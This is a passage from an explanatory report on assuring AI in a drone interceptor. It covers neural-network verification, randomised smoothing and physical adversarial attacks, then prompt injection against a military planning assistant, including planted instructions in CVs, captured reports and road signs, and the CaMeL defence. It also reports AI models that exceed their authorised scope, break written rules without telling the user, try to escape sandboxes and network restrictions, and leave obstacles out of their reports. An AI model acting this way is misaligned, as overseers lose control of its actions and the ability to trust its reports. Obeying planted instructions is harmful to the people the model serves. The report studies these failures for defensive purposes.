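No verifier is likely to be fast for every network, because the problem is NP-complete. It belongs to the class NP because anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it. To show that it is as hard as any problem in that class, Katz and colleagues converted a standard puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle asks whether one can set a list of variables to true or false so that every clause, such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*", is true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single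 unit is enough to evaluate a clause with terms *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃:

*y* = 1 − max(0, 1 − (*q*₁ + *q*₂ + *q*₃))

The result is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 otherwise. The network adds the results for all *n* clauses, and the puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes the sum equal *n*. A verifier that was fast for every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and nobody has found a method that does. But this is the worst case, and on the ACAS Xu networks Reluplex had to split far fewer than 300 units to reach an answer.

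### The 2026 verification competition

Verifiers have improved a great deal since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools answered all 186 questions in the ACAS Xu set, each within a 116-second limit. The tools proved that the property held in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47. The set includes property 7, on which Reluplex had run out of time.

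The main track of the competition had 3,373 questions about 467 networks, the largest with 138 million parameters. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of them, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Results varied considerably between sets.

| Networks | Size | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of a small drone's controller | 275 parameters | 80 of 80 |
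| ACAS Xu | 13,000 parameters | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 parameters | 62 of 62 |
| Classifiers for small pictures in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 160 of 200 |
| Hard questions about classifiers trained to be robust | Seven-layer image networks | 38 of 60 |

These rates don't predict how a verifier would do on the interceptor's classifier. Participants voted on which sets belonged in the main track, and toolmakers could tune their programs to those sets. Some proposers had removed easy questions, and others chose networks that suit verification. Network size is also a poor guide to difficulty. The questions about the network with 138 million parameters range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 values in the picture.

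The way developers train a network matters at least as much. For the hard set, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained the same wide network design in two ways on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. The version trained to withstand changes of up to 2 grey levels labelled 85 per cent of unaltered test pictures correctly, but α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 14 per cent of the robustness questions. For the version trained for 8 levels, it ran out of time on only about 1 per cent, even though the proofs had to cover larger changes. But that version labelled only 58 per cent of the unaltered pictures correctly. Its *certified accuracy*, the share of test pictures that it labels correctly with a proof that no permitted change alters the label, was 35 per cent. An interceptor with such a classifier would be easier to verify but worse at recognising aircraft.

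Certified accuracy also depends on sampling, as ordinary test results do. Each proof covers only pictures close to one recorded picture, and the interceptor's camera will deliver a new one every tenth of a second. To apply the result to those new pictures, the test team has to argue that its sample represents them.

Eight of the thirteen verifiers in the competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner made one such error, and the fourth-placed tool made 94. The runner-up, Vibecheck, made none, although two researchers at Stony Brook University had built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. A safety authority would want more evidence than a clean record in one competition. The organisers hope eventually to require the tools to support their verdicts with proofs that an independent program could check.

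Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round, so an input close to the boundary between two labels can get a different label on another machine. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that, because of rounding, they could not guarantee that Reluplex's results were correct. If the interceptor runs with weights rounded to 8 bits, the team should verify that version rather than the one it trained.

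### Randomised smoothing

A different method works for networks of any size because it treats the network as a black box. In randomised smoothing, a computer makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, lets the network label them all, and takes the most frequent label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this vote cannot change as long as the altered picture is less than a distance *R* from the original:

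*R* = (*σ*/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

*σ* is the strength of the noise, *p*A is the probability that a noisy copy receives the winning label, and *p*B is the probability for the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

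The guarantee holds because the noisy copies of two similar pictures overlap heavily, so the network's votes on them cannot differ much. To find the exact limit, Cohen and colleagues worked out which network would be the easiest to fool, given the votes. That network separates two labels with a flat boundary at right angles to the enemy's change. Even it keeps its majority up to the distance *R*, but it can lose that majority beyond *R*. Nobody can therefore prove a larger radius from the votes alone.

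Suppose *σ* is 0.5 and 99 per cent of the noisy copies of an airliner picture receive the label "airliner", while the other 1 per cent receive "attack drone". Then

*R* = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 1.16

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. If the enemy spreads the change evenly across them, each value can move by 1.16 / √150,528, or about 0.003, which is roughly three-quarters of one grey level out of 255.

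A 50-by-50-pixel patch contains 7,500 values, and each can change by up to 1, so the patch can move the picture by up to √7,500, or about 87. That is about 75 times the guaranteed distance. Even turning a single black pixel white changes three values by 1, moving the picture by √3, or about 1.73, which exceeds the guaranteed distance.

More computing hardly increases *R*. The probabilities must be estimated from a sample, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) gives the usual settings as 100,000 noisy copies per picture and a 0.1 per cent chance of a false certificate. Even if all 100,000 copies received the same label, *R* would be only about 1.9. Certifying every picture in flight, at ten pictures a second, would take a million runs of the network per second.

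Cohen and colleagues measured certified accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The last column gives ordinary accuracy for the same smoothed classifier.

| Distance covered | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Researchers have since raised these percentages with better networks, but the formula still limits the radius.

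### Why larger distances are not the answer

Engineers need more than methods that prove robustness over greater distances, because beyond some distance a classifier should change its label. With a change of 87, an enemy can cover a small aircraft in the picture with an image of an attack drone, which changes the correct label. A classifier that kept its label for every picture within that distance would get this one wrong.

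Local robustness requires the label to stay the same when the picture changes slightly, but it does not require the label to be right. A classifier that labels everything an attack drone is therefore robust at every picture and for every *ε*. If the interceptor's network mistakes a light aircraft against a low sun for a drone, a verifier might well prove that it makes the same mistake for every slightly altered version of the picture.

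The most important property is that the interceptor's classifier never labels a crewed aircraft as an attack drone, but this cannot be specified in terms of pixels. The same problem hindered requirements analysis under MIL-STD-882E. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the US National Academies, raises it for civilian systems by asking how one would specify that an image contains a car. The report calls the attacks covered by formal methods "highly restrictive" and adds that the methods do not scale to large, deep networks, so engineers have to rely on testing instead.

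Some researchers describe the permitted changes in physical terms instead. In one set of problems from the 2026 competition, the camera moves or turns while viewing an object indoors, and the best tools solved 99 of 100. But the movements were tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 of a degree, and an interceptor moves much farther than that between two pictures.

Another approach joins the network to a second one that generates its input images. For an aircraft that taxis by camera, the verifier works with four numbers: the aircraft's position across the taxiway, its heading error, and two that vary the surroundings. Nine tools answered all 60 questions in this set. The proofs are about meaningful conditions, but they cover only scenes that the second network can generate, which leaves out an unfamiliar decoy.

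Other methods, designed for patches, compare the labels a network gives when different parts of a picture are hidden, and can guarantee the result against one patch up to a fixed size. This is useful against a known type of sticker, but the guarantee does not extend to a repainted aircraft, a decoy with a new shape, or smoke across half the picture.

### Attacks in the physical world

Camouflage, decoys and patches are large changes, and they don't have to be invisible. A soldier may notice an odd pattern painted on a drone, but no soldier is looking through the interceptor's camera when it flies without a radio link. The National Academies note that researchers have fooled vision systems in the real world with stickers and other modifications. Physical attacks are harder than digital ones in some respects, because the pattern has to work from different distances and angles, in changing light,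 and through a camera the attacker does not control.

Defences have had a poor record even against small digital changes. Cohen and colleagues observed in 2019 that stronger attacks had later defeated most defences that came without a proof. The National Academies found in 2025 that researchers had not got much beyond 70 per cent on RobustBench, a public benchmark that measures accuracy under attack. At that level, an attacker with full control over the pixels would succeed against roughly three pictures in ten.

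DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has run two programmes on the subject. GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) supported research on defences and ways of evaluating them. Its participants released open-source testing tools and a collection of photographs of printed patches in public places, which other researchers can use to test defences against physical attacks. SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is meant to create a team that attacks fielded AI-enabled military systems under operational conditions, as an enemy would.

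Releasing tools does not show how often a particular weapon can be deceived. *Software-Defined Defence*, a white paper from the German research institute fortiss (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), argues that civilian methods were never designed for contested conditions and that armed forces need to find out what must be added. Its timetable includes establishing adversarial testing in 2026 and 2027 and an open robustness benchmark in the years up to 2029. European buyers may therefore have to wait for comparable figures on military recognition systems.

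### Why an attack has no failure rate

A relay that sticks once in 20,000 flights does so whether or not the enemy knows about it, so engineers can count the failures and expect roughly the same rate next year. An enemy might, however, find a painted pattern that makes the interceptor's classifier mistake attack drones for gliders. This error may never have occurred before, but it can then occur on every flight against a drone with that pattern, and in every interceptor at once, because they all carry the same weights. Earlier tests could not have estimated the error rate because it depends on what the enemy knows and decides.

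The weighted average of the error rates *e*₁ to *e*ₙ in different conditions therefore no longer applies. Against an opponent who knows the weaknesses and can choose freely among the conditions, the overall rate becomes

*E*(attack) = max(*e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₙ)

A single condition with an error rate near 1 brings the whole figure close to 1, however rare that condition was in the tests.

Joint safety and security analysis deals with this by using one list of hazards for both kinds of cause. For each hazard, safety engineers ask which faults and insufficiencies could lead to it, and security engineers ask which inputs an opponent could reach to cause it. Security engineers rate the effort an attack would take instead of its probability. ISO/SAE 21434, the car industry's cybersecurity standard, offers a scheme for rating this effort by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment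 required. These ratings can change suddenly. If the enemy recovers a crashed interceptor and copies its neural network's weights, inside knowledge is no longer an obstacle, and the team has to repeat the analysis.

The team can then assume that the attack succeeds and calculate the resulting rate of wrong engagements. The interceptor's safety budget allows 1 wrong engagement in 1,000,000 encounters and relies on the classifier to reduce the rate by a factor of 100. If an enemy can make the classifier err at will, the rate rises to 1 in 10,000, the failure rate of the interlocks, provided the enemy cannot defeat the interlocks too. A programme that needs 1 in 1,000,000 under attack would have to achieve it with the interlocks alone.

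Analysing safety and security together also reveals measures that work against each other. The transponder interlock protects crewed aircraft, but it gives the enemy a reason to fit attack drones with transponders. If the interceptor accepted only signals with a secret code, it would ignore imitations, but also the genuine signal from an ordinary light aircraft. A safety engineer working alone might miss the first problem, and a security engineer the second. The cross-check against the airfield's radar partly solves this, because a drone transmitting an airliner's signal would also have to fly like an airliner to pass.

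The enemy can paint its own drones but has little opportunity to paint an airliner, so the easiest attack is to disguise a drone so that the interceptor holds its fire. This leaves the airfield unprotected but causes none of the three main hazards. Crewed aircraft may be endangered later if the developers respond by retraining the classifier so that the interceptor fires at anything that might be a disguised drone.

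### Where proof works well

The case for verification is much stronger when a network is small and engineers can state exactly what it should do. Suppose the interceptor steers with a separate learned controller that receives its position, speed and heading and produces a rate of turn. One requirement might be:

> If the drone is within 200 metres of the boundary of its area and heading outward, the controller shall command an inward turn of at least 10 degrees per second.

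The requirement uses only numbers that the controller receives or produces, so a verifier can check it for all positions, speeds and headings at once. It resembles the ACAS Xu properties, and this kind of controller need not be larger than the ACAS Xu networks. The requirement also concerns one of the interceptor's main hazards, leaving the area.

An enemy also has fewer options against the controller. An enemy can show a camera an astronomical number of different pictures, whereas the controller has only a handful of inputs, and the proof covers every combination of their permitted values. The enemy can still falsify those inputs, for instance by interfering with satellite navigation, and the controller would then respond correctly to a false position.

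The 2026 competition included several sets of problems of this type. For the network that estimates how long an aircraft part will last, engineers at Collins Aerospace required, among other things, that certain sensor readings produce an estimate within a given range. Seven tools solved all 62 problems. Another set concerned safety certificates for controllers, which must hold in every system state within stated limits. Three tools solved all 12 problems, producing six proofs and six counterexamples.

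Proving what a controller will output does not establish how the aircraft will fly. Katz and colleagues showed what advice the ACAS Xu networks give, but not whether aircraft that follow it avoid each other. Proving that also requires a model of how the aircraft moves. The competition's small-drone set includes a motion model, but it is a neural network that approximates the drone's motion, and the real drone can behave differently because of wind, a damaged propeller or a slow motor. A simple monitor around the controller may achieve the same result with less effort.

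The language-model assistant is far beyond what verifiers can handle. The competition's text problems use networks with a single hidden layer of 128 units, which sort sentences into two classes after another model has turned each sentence into 30 numbers. A proof covers a range of values for those numbers, and it is hard to tell which sentences fall inside that range. No comparable proof exists for a model that writes whole plans, let alone one that holds when someone manipulates the model's prompt.

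For the controller, however, a proof links the network's particular weights to a written requirement, which code analysis under MIL-STD-882E could not do. After retraining, the team can run the verifier again, in minutes if the network is as small as the ACAS Xu networks.

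## Can a language model stay predictable when its prompt is manipulated?

No verifier can handle the interceptor's language-model assistant, so evidence that it is predictable has to come from measured failure rates and the design of the software around it. An enemy can attack the assistant by getting text into its input. Prompt manipulation is input that makes a language model follow an outsider's instructions. It is called prompt injection when the input is in material the model processes, such as a captured report.

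### Where armed forces use language models

Public accounts of military language models mix plans, demonstrations and real use. Thunderforge is one of the plans. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced in March 2025 that, under this project, the company Scale AI and its partners would build planning aids for American commands in the Pacific and Europe. Readers can learn from a contract announcement what the customer wants, but little about how well the product works.

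Some demonstrations go further and have the model propose military actions. In 2023 the software company Palantir released a video of a scenario it had staged, in which an operator questions a chatbot, sends a drone for a closer look at enemy equipment, and receives three proposed ways of attacking it. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024), of the US Army's research laboratory, used a language model to draft courses of action and tested them in a military version of the computer game StarCraft II.

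Militaries use language models mostly for staff work. MIT Technology Review reported in April 2025 that intelligence officers of a US Marine unit had used them on a Pacific deployment the year before to translate and summarise foreign news and to help write intelligence reports. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a site that gives its staff access to commercial chatbots. None of these examples involves a language model sending orders directly to a weapon. The airfield's assistant would go further than these tools, because its drafts set where a weapon may fly.

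Researchers also propose language-model agents for drones. An agent is a model that runs in a loop and can call tools, such as a database or a route planner. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed such agents in drones and other vehicles, power grids, supercomputing and communication networks. It found that all four fields lacked safety guarantees under adversarial conditions.

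### Orders and data in one stream

A language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For the interceptor's assistant, the sequence starts with the developers' standing instructions, continues with the officer's request, and ends with the reports that the software has fetched. The model uses the whole sequence to calculate a probability for each possible next token, adds one token, and repeats the calculation. Developers can mark where a report begins and ends and train the model to disregard instructions between the marks. But the marks are tokens too, and nothing in the calculation prevents a sentence in a report from affecting the output as an instruction would.

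In David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) illustrates this with a recruitment model that scores CVs. One candidate hides a line of text in a CV instructing the model to approve it. The candidate has no access to the system beyond supplying a document. At the airfield, that document might be a report recovered from a crashed attack drone, with a planted instruction to widen the engagement area. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls this agent hijacking.

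Manipulative text can reach a model through a camera if the model accepts images. In *CHAI* (2025), Burbano and colleagues put signs with written commands into scenes that such models were interpreting for drones and ground vehicles. The signs changed decisions such as where a drone should land. They work because the model reads them correctly, unlike patterns that make a classifier misread a picture.

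### Random draws and sensitivity to wording

Language models are also unpredictable for two reasons that need no enemy. One is sampling, the weighted random draw that picks each token. The model gives every candidate token *i* a score *z*ᵢ, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

*P*(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

*T* is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the assistant is writing the hour at which an order lapses, and the only serious candidates are "03" with a score of 5 and "05" with a score of 2. At a temperature of 1, it writes "05" in 4.7 per cent of drafts. At 0.5 this falls to 0.25 per cent, and as the temperature approaches zero the software always picks "03". (On a busy server, small differences in rounding can still change an output now and then.)

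A language model can also be sensitive to wording. At 2300, "until 0300" and "for the next four hours" mean the same thing, but the model may interpret only one of them correctly. Lowering the temperature doesn't fix this, because it makes the answer to each wording more consistent but the two answers can still differ. Testers can measure the problem by rewording each request in many ways and comparing the results. Having officers enter times and areas in a form avoids it.

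Prompt injection can succeed without any randomness. With the temperature at zero and the wording fixed, the assistant may follow a planted instruction every time. Repeatability even helps an enemy who has a copy of the system, because a text that worked on the copy will work again on the same input.

### What developers measured in 2026

Developers report the results of such attacks in system cards, the documents on capabilities and safety tests that they publish with a new model. In July 2026 Anthropic published results for its model Claude Opus 5 in several settings. The table shows the results for the version that writes out its reasoning before answering.

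| Setting | Test design | Successful attempts | Scenarios breached at least once | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed tasks | 1,130 attacks from people who competed to hijack leading models in 28 scenarios | 0.2% on one attempt, 2.0% within 15 | Not given | Not given |
| Writing software | Automated attacker, 40 scenarios, 200 attempts at each | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% of attempts, 4 of 40 scenarios |
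| Operating a computer through its screen | Automated attacker, 14 scenarios, 200 attempts at each | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios |
| Using a web browser | Attacks by professional testers, 129 scenarios, 10 attempts at each | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | None |

The safeguards are filters that inspect incoming material and, in the browser test, a second filter that blocks dangerous actions.

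The successes were spread unevenly across scenarios, which the averages don't show. In the browser test, about 48 of 1,290 attempts (3.70 per cent) succeeded, all in 11 scenarios. More than four in ten attempts in those scenarios worked. An enemy who finds the right kind of document therefore has a much higher chance of success than the average.

The mixed-task test also compared models from different companies. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded in 16.5 per cent of cases against Meta's Muse Spark, 20.0 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9 per cent against the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. Anthropic ran its own models without extra safeguards and reached the others through their public services, which may have had some, so the set-up does not obviously favour Claude.

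OpenAI's own tests rank its models in the opposite order. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), attacks hidden in outside content succeeded 3.77 per cent of the time against Sol and 2.94 per cent against Luna. Attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded against Sol only about 0.05 per cent of the time. A buyer can't apply a rate from one test to another system, or even assume that the safer model in one test will be safer in another.

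The security firm Gray Swan, which helped to build the mixed-task test, earlier ran a public competition. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed it with the American and British AI institutes and several developers. Their paper, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and that at least some of the attacks on each model succeeded. Contestants also had to keep the user from noticing. This requirement is the more worrying one for the airfield, because the officer can only reject a draft that looks wrong.

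In December 2026 Gray Swan began publishing its own comparisons. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports how often an attacker succeeded within 15 attacks: 2.3 per cent of the time for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with Anthropic's models close behind, and 94.3 per cent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7 per cent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Nemotron is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it. Such models suit armed forces that do not want to send secret plans to a company's servers, because the models can run on a closed network. But an enemy can download the same weights and practise attacks on them in private.

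### One per cent, a hundred times

An attack that works 1 per cent of the time has a 63 per cent chance of working at least once in 100 independent attempts, since 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. That rate is realistic. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that an attacker who combined known techniques got through 1 per cent of the time in Anthropic's tests, and calls this a meaningful risk.

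Real attempts are not independent, and several published results show how far from independent they are. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The figures for Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model that was operating a computer through its screen, come from VentureBeat.

| Model | Success on one attempt | Attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
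|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |

Assuming that attempts are independent overstates the danger, because if a planted text fails in one scenario, a similar text will probably fail there too. But the measured success rate still rises with each increase in the number of attempts, so the rate for a single attempt is a poor guide to the risk from an opponent who keeps trying.

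Anthropic argues that real attackers are worse off than its testers, because they usually do not know the target system well and each failed attempt may give them away. This is reasonable for a criminal who targets a company, but a hostile army has more options. It can plant text in wrecked drones, in radio messages it expects the other side to intercept, and in online posts that analysts collect. It may also capture a ground station and practise on it.

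### Can developers remove the flaw?

Many security engineers compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. If a website builds a database command by pasting in a visitor's name, a visitor can type a fragment of a command instead and make the database run it. Engineers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the name separately, so the database never treats what the visitor typed as a command.

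David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, warns that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because a language model only predicts the next token and has no separation between instructions and data to enforce. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that an outsider can manipulate into using its privileges. He advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and says that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

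Falling attack rates give some reason for optimism. On the same software-writing test, the rate dropped from 7.03 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.56 per cent for Opus 5, released in the same year. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* highlights the browser test, where no attack got past the safeguards in any of the 129 scenarios, but it also notes OpenAI's admission in December that the problem may never be fully solved.

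If no attack succeeds in 129 scenarios, the 3/*n* rule shows only that fewer than about 2.3 per cent of similar scenarios are vulnerable to similar attackers. A newer model can also be more vulnerable than an older one. In the browser test without safeguards, VentureBeat gives a rate of 5.9 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and Anthropic reports 29.7 per cent for the later Mythos 5. A programme that updates its assistant to a newer model would therefore have to measure again, just as it would after retraining the classifier.

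### Training and filters

Most defences try to make the model or the software around it better at ignoring planted instructions. Developers train the model on attacks. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that learns to attack OpenAI's other models, so that developers can find weaknesses and train against them before release. Developers also mark outside material as data, as in Microsoft's spotlighting, and use filters to inspect the material before the model acts on it or the action before the software carries it out.

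These methods can considerably reduce the rate of successful attacks, but that rate covers only the attacks somebody tried. A flight test gives the same kind of assurance. David C particularly doubts filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He warns buyers about products that claim to stop prompt injection altogether.

The benefit of filters also varies between models. In the software-writing test, filters cut the share of successful attempts against Opus 5 by about two-thirds. They made almost no difference to that share for Mythos 5, and attackers breached 11 of the 40 scenarios with filters and 8 without them. Anthropic says that an attack must defeat two filters in its browser safeguards, one on incoming text and one on outgoing actions, and that the two fail independently. That assumption needs its own evidence, because if both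 filters are learned models, an enemy might design a text that passes both, and they would fail together as Knight and Leveson's programs did.

### How CaMeL separates orders from data

Other designs limit what the model can do if planted text fools it. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, presents one such system, called CaMeL. It uses two language models and a piece of ordinary software called the interpreter.

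Suppose the officer asks for a plan based on the standing order, with the expected direction of attack taken from the latest reports. In a system built like CaMeL, the following happens:

1. A *privileged* model reads the officer's request but not the reports. It writes a short program: fetch the standing order, copy the area, expiry time and target type from it, fetch the reports, extract the direction, and submit a draft.
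2. The interpreter runs this program line by line. A report cannot add a line or change one, because the model that wrote the program never saw the report.
3. When the program needs the direction of attack, a *quarantined* model reads the reports and returns a single compass direction. It cannot call any tools, and the interpreter treats its answer as data.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with the people who may see it. A value calculated from several others inherits all their labels.
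5. Before any action with consequences, the interpreter compares the labels with a written policy. The policy for submitting a draft might require that the area come from the standing order alone. If the labels show otherwise, the interpreter stops or asks the officer.

The labels are necessary because a fixed program can still do harm with false data. Debenedetti and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to send a document to a coworker whose address is in some meeting notes. Someone who can edit the notes cannot change the program but can replace the address, so the program would send the document to a stranger. The policy prevents this by checking whether the recipient is allowed to read the document.

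CaMeL thus guarantees that no text in the report can change the area in the draft, provided that the interpreter and the policy are correct and the standing order is genuine. Engineers can examine those conditions by conventional means, because the interpreter and the policy are hand-written, like the program in the interlock. They do not have to estimate how often the language model resists manipulation.

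An assistant protected by CaMeL completes fewer tasks. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, an agent completed 77 per cent of tasks with CaMeL and 84 per cent without it. CaMeL is particularly weak when the next step depends on what a document says, as when a user asks an assistant to do whatever an email requests, because the privileged model must write the program without access to the email. Somebody also has to write the policies. If they are too strict, users will get many requests for permission and tend to approve them without looking.

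According to PYMNTS, Microsoft's FIDES also tracks where information comes from in order to block prompt injection deterministically. David C reports a simpler rule that two developers worked out in an online discussion: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Under this rule, an assistant at an airfield that reads a captured enemy report would lose all its privileges, because the enemy has none there.

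### The planted instruction at the airfield

The first case is an assistant with a well-trained model but no separation. It reads the standing order and the captured report in one prompt and writes the plan itself. Suppose a planted instruction to widen the area succeeds 0.2 per cent of the time, the rate for a single attempt on Opus 5 in the mixed-task test. If the enemy gets ten such reports into the system every night for 90 nights, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one plan contains the wider area is over 80 per cent. If all 900 reports are so alike that they succeed or fail together, the chance is still 0.2 per cent. The safety engineer has no good way to choose a figure between these two, because the right one depends on how inventive the enemy is.

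With a design like CaMeL's, the result depends on which part of the plan the enemy wants to change.

| Part of the plan | Permitted source | What a planted text can do |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Standing order | Nothing |
| Expiry time | Standing order | Nothing |
| Target type | Standing order | Nothing |
| Expected direction of attack | Reports | Make it wrong |
| Written summary for the officer | Order and reports | Mislead the officer |

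The first three rows correspond to the interceptor's three main hazards. Planted text can no longer cause these hazards through the draft, although the classifier can still mistake an aircraft for a drone. In the fourth row, the enemy can still use a false direction to make the interceptor wait on the wrong side of the airfield, where it protects nobody. This would be a mission failure rather than an unintended engagement. CaMeL does not prevent it because a direction is a permitted kind of data, even when it is false. An ordinary lie in a captured report would have the same effect on a human analyst.

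The last row shows a way around the guarantee. The officer might read in a summary that the attack will come from beyond the boundary, along with a recommendation for a larger area, and then change the standing order. Studying the software can't show how often officers would notice, but developers can at least show the officer which sentences come from captured material, because the interpreter has kept the labels.

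The separation also delays the response to some real threats. On some nights, a genuine report will show attack drones gathering just outside the area. The assistant cannot act on it until someone with the authority to change the order does so, even if everyone at the airfield would want it to.

### Why GPT-6.1 Astra stayed unreleased

It is easier to write the limit into the prompt, for example by telling the assistant never to draft a plan beyond the airfield boundary. But evidence from 2026 shows that models sometimes exceed such limits even when nobody is attacking them.

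On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond the scope of its authorised tasks without checking back. In some tests it also inaccurately described what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" in either respect. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe.

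OpenAI had made the model more persistent, so it gave up less often on difficult tasks, and Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within bounds. The same trade-off would affect the interceptor's assistant. If a more persistent model cannot find a plan that covers the expected attack within the permitted area, it is more likely to produce one that goes outside that area.

The press accounts give no failure rates and all rely on what OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal, so outsiders cannot judge how often the problem occurred. They show that a leading developer, with a commercial reason to release the model, could not make the model stay within its authorisation reliably enough to meet the developer's own standards. This failure is different from prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the model's predecessor, includes separate tests for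 prompt injection and for obeying restrictions, and a military buyer would need results for both.

Anthropic reports that a near-final version of Claude Opus 5 broke a written instruction not to use command-line tools to fetch web pages. When the permitted tool could not open a page, the model wrote in its reasoning that a literal reading of the rule would be absurd and that the rule did not apply. It then fetched the page with a command-line tool and did not tell the user. Anthropic found attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions in less than 0.01 per cent of the outputs it monitored. An earlier version of the model tried to reach the web from inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, by a method similar to one that had worked for another model elsewhere. The request failed because this sandbox did not have the same weakness.

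OpenAI used a barrier of the second kind after an incident on 20 September, when a different model got through a gap in its network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring software raised an alarm after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI halted training of its most capable models. It resumed training only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

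OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's statement in the system card that the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. The officer at the airfield could therefore receive a draft that does not mention the missing radar feed.

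A sentence in the assistant's prompt about the boundary is therefore just another input to the model. A separate program that rejects any draft containing a coordinate outside the boundary works whether or not the model follows that sentence.

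## What can fixed mission constraints guarantee?

A mission constraint is a limit on place, time, target type or number of engagements that people set before a mission. Even if the approved plan stays inside a boundary, the interceptor must also stay inside it during flight. If a simple program on the interceptor enforces the limit, the limit should hold whatever the classifier or language model does, provided the program can measure what the limit refers to.

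### The clause in Directive 3000.09

American policy requires such limits. Under Directive 3000.09, testing, training and procedures must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time frame and geographic area consistent with what its commander and operator intend. A weapon that cannot do this must end the engagement or obtain further input from the operator. The Department of Defense applies this clause to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including those it exempts from senior review.

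The Department of Defense's 2012 version included only the time limit. Scharre (2023) notes that the 2023 edition added the geographic limit but also replaced "ensure" with the weaker "provide sufficient confidence". The new wording is closer to what tests can provide, but it doesn't define how much confidence is sufficient.

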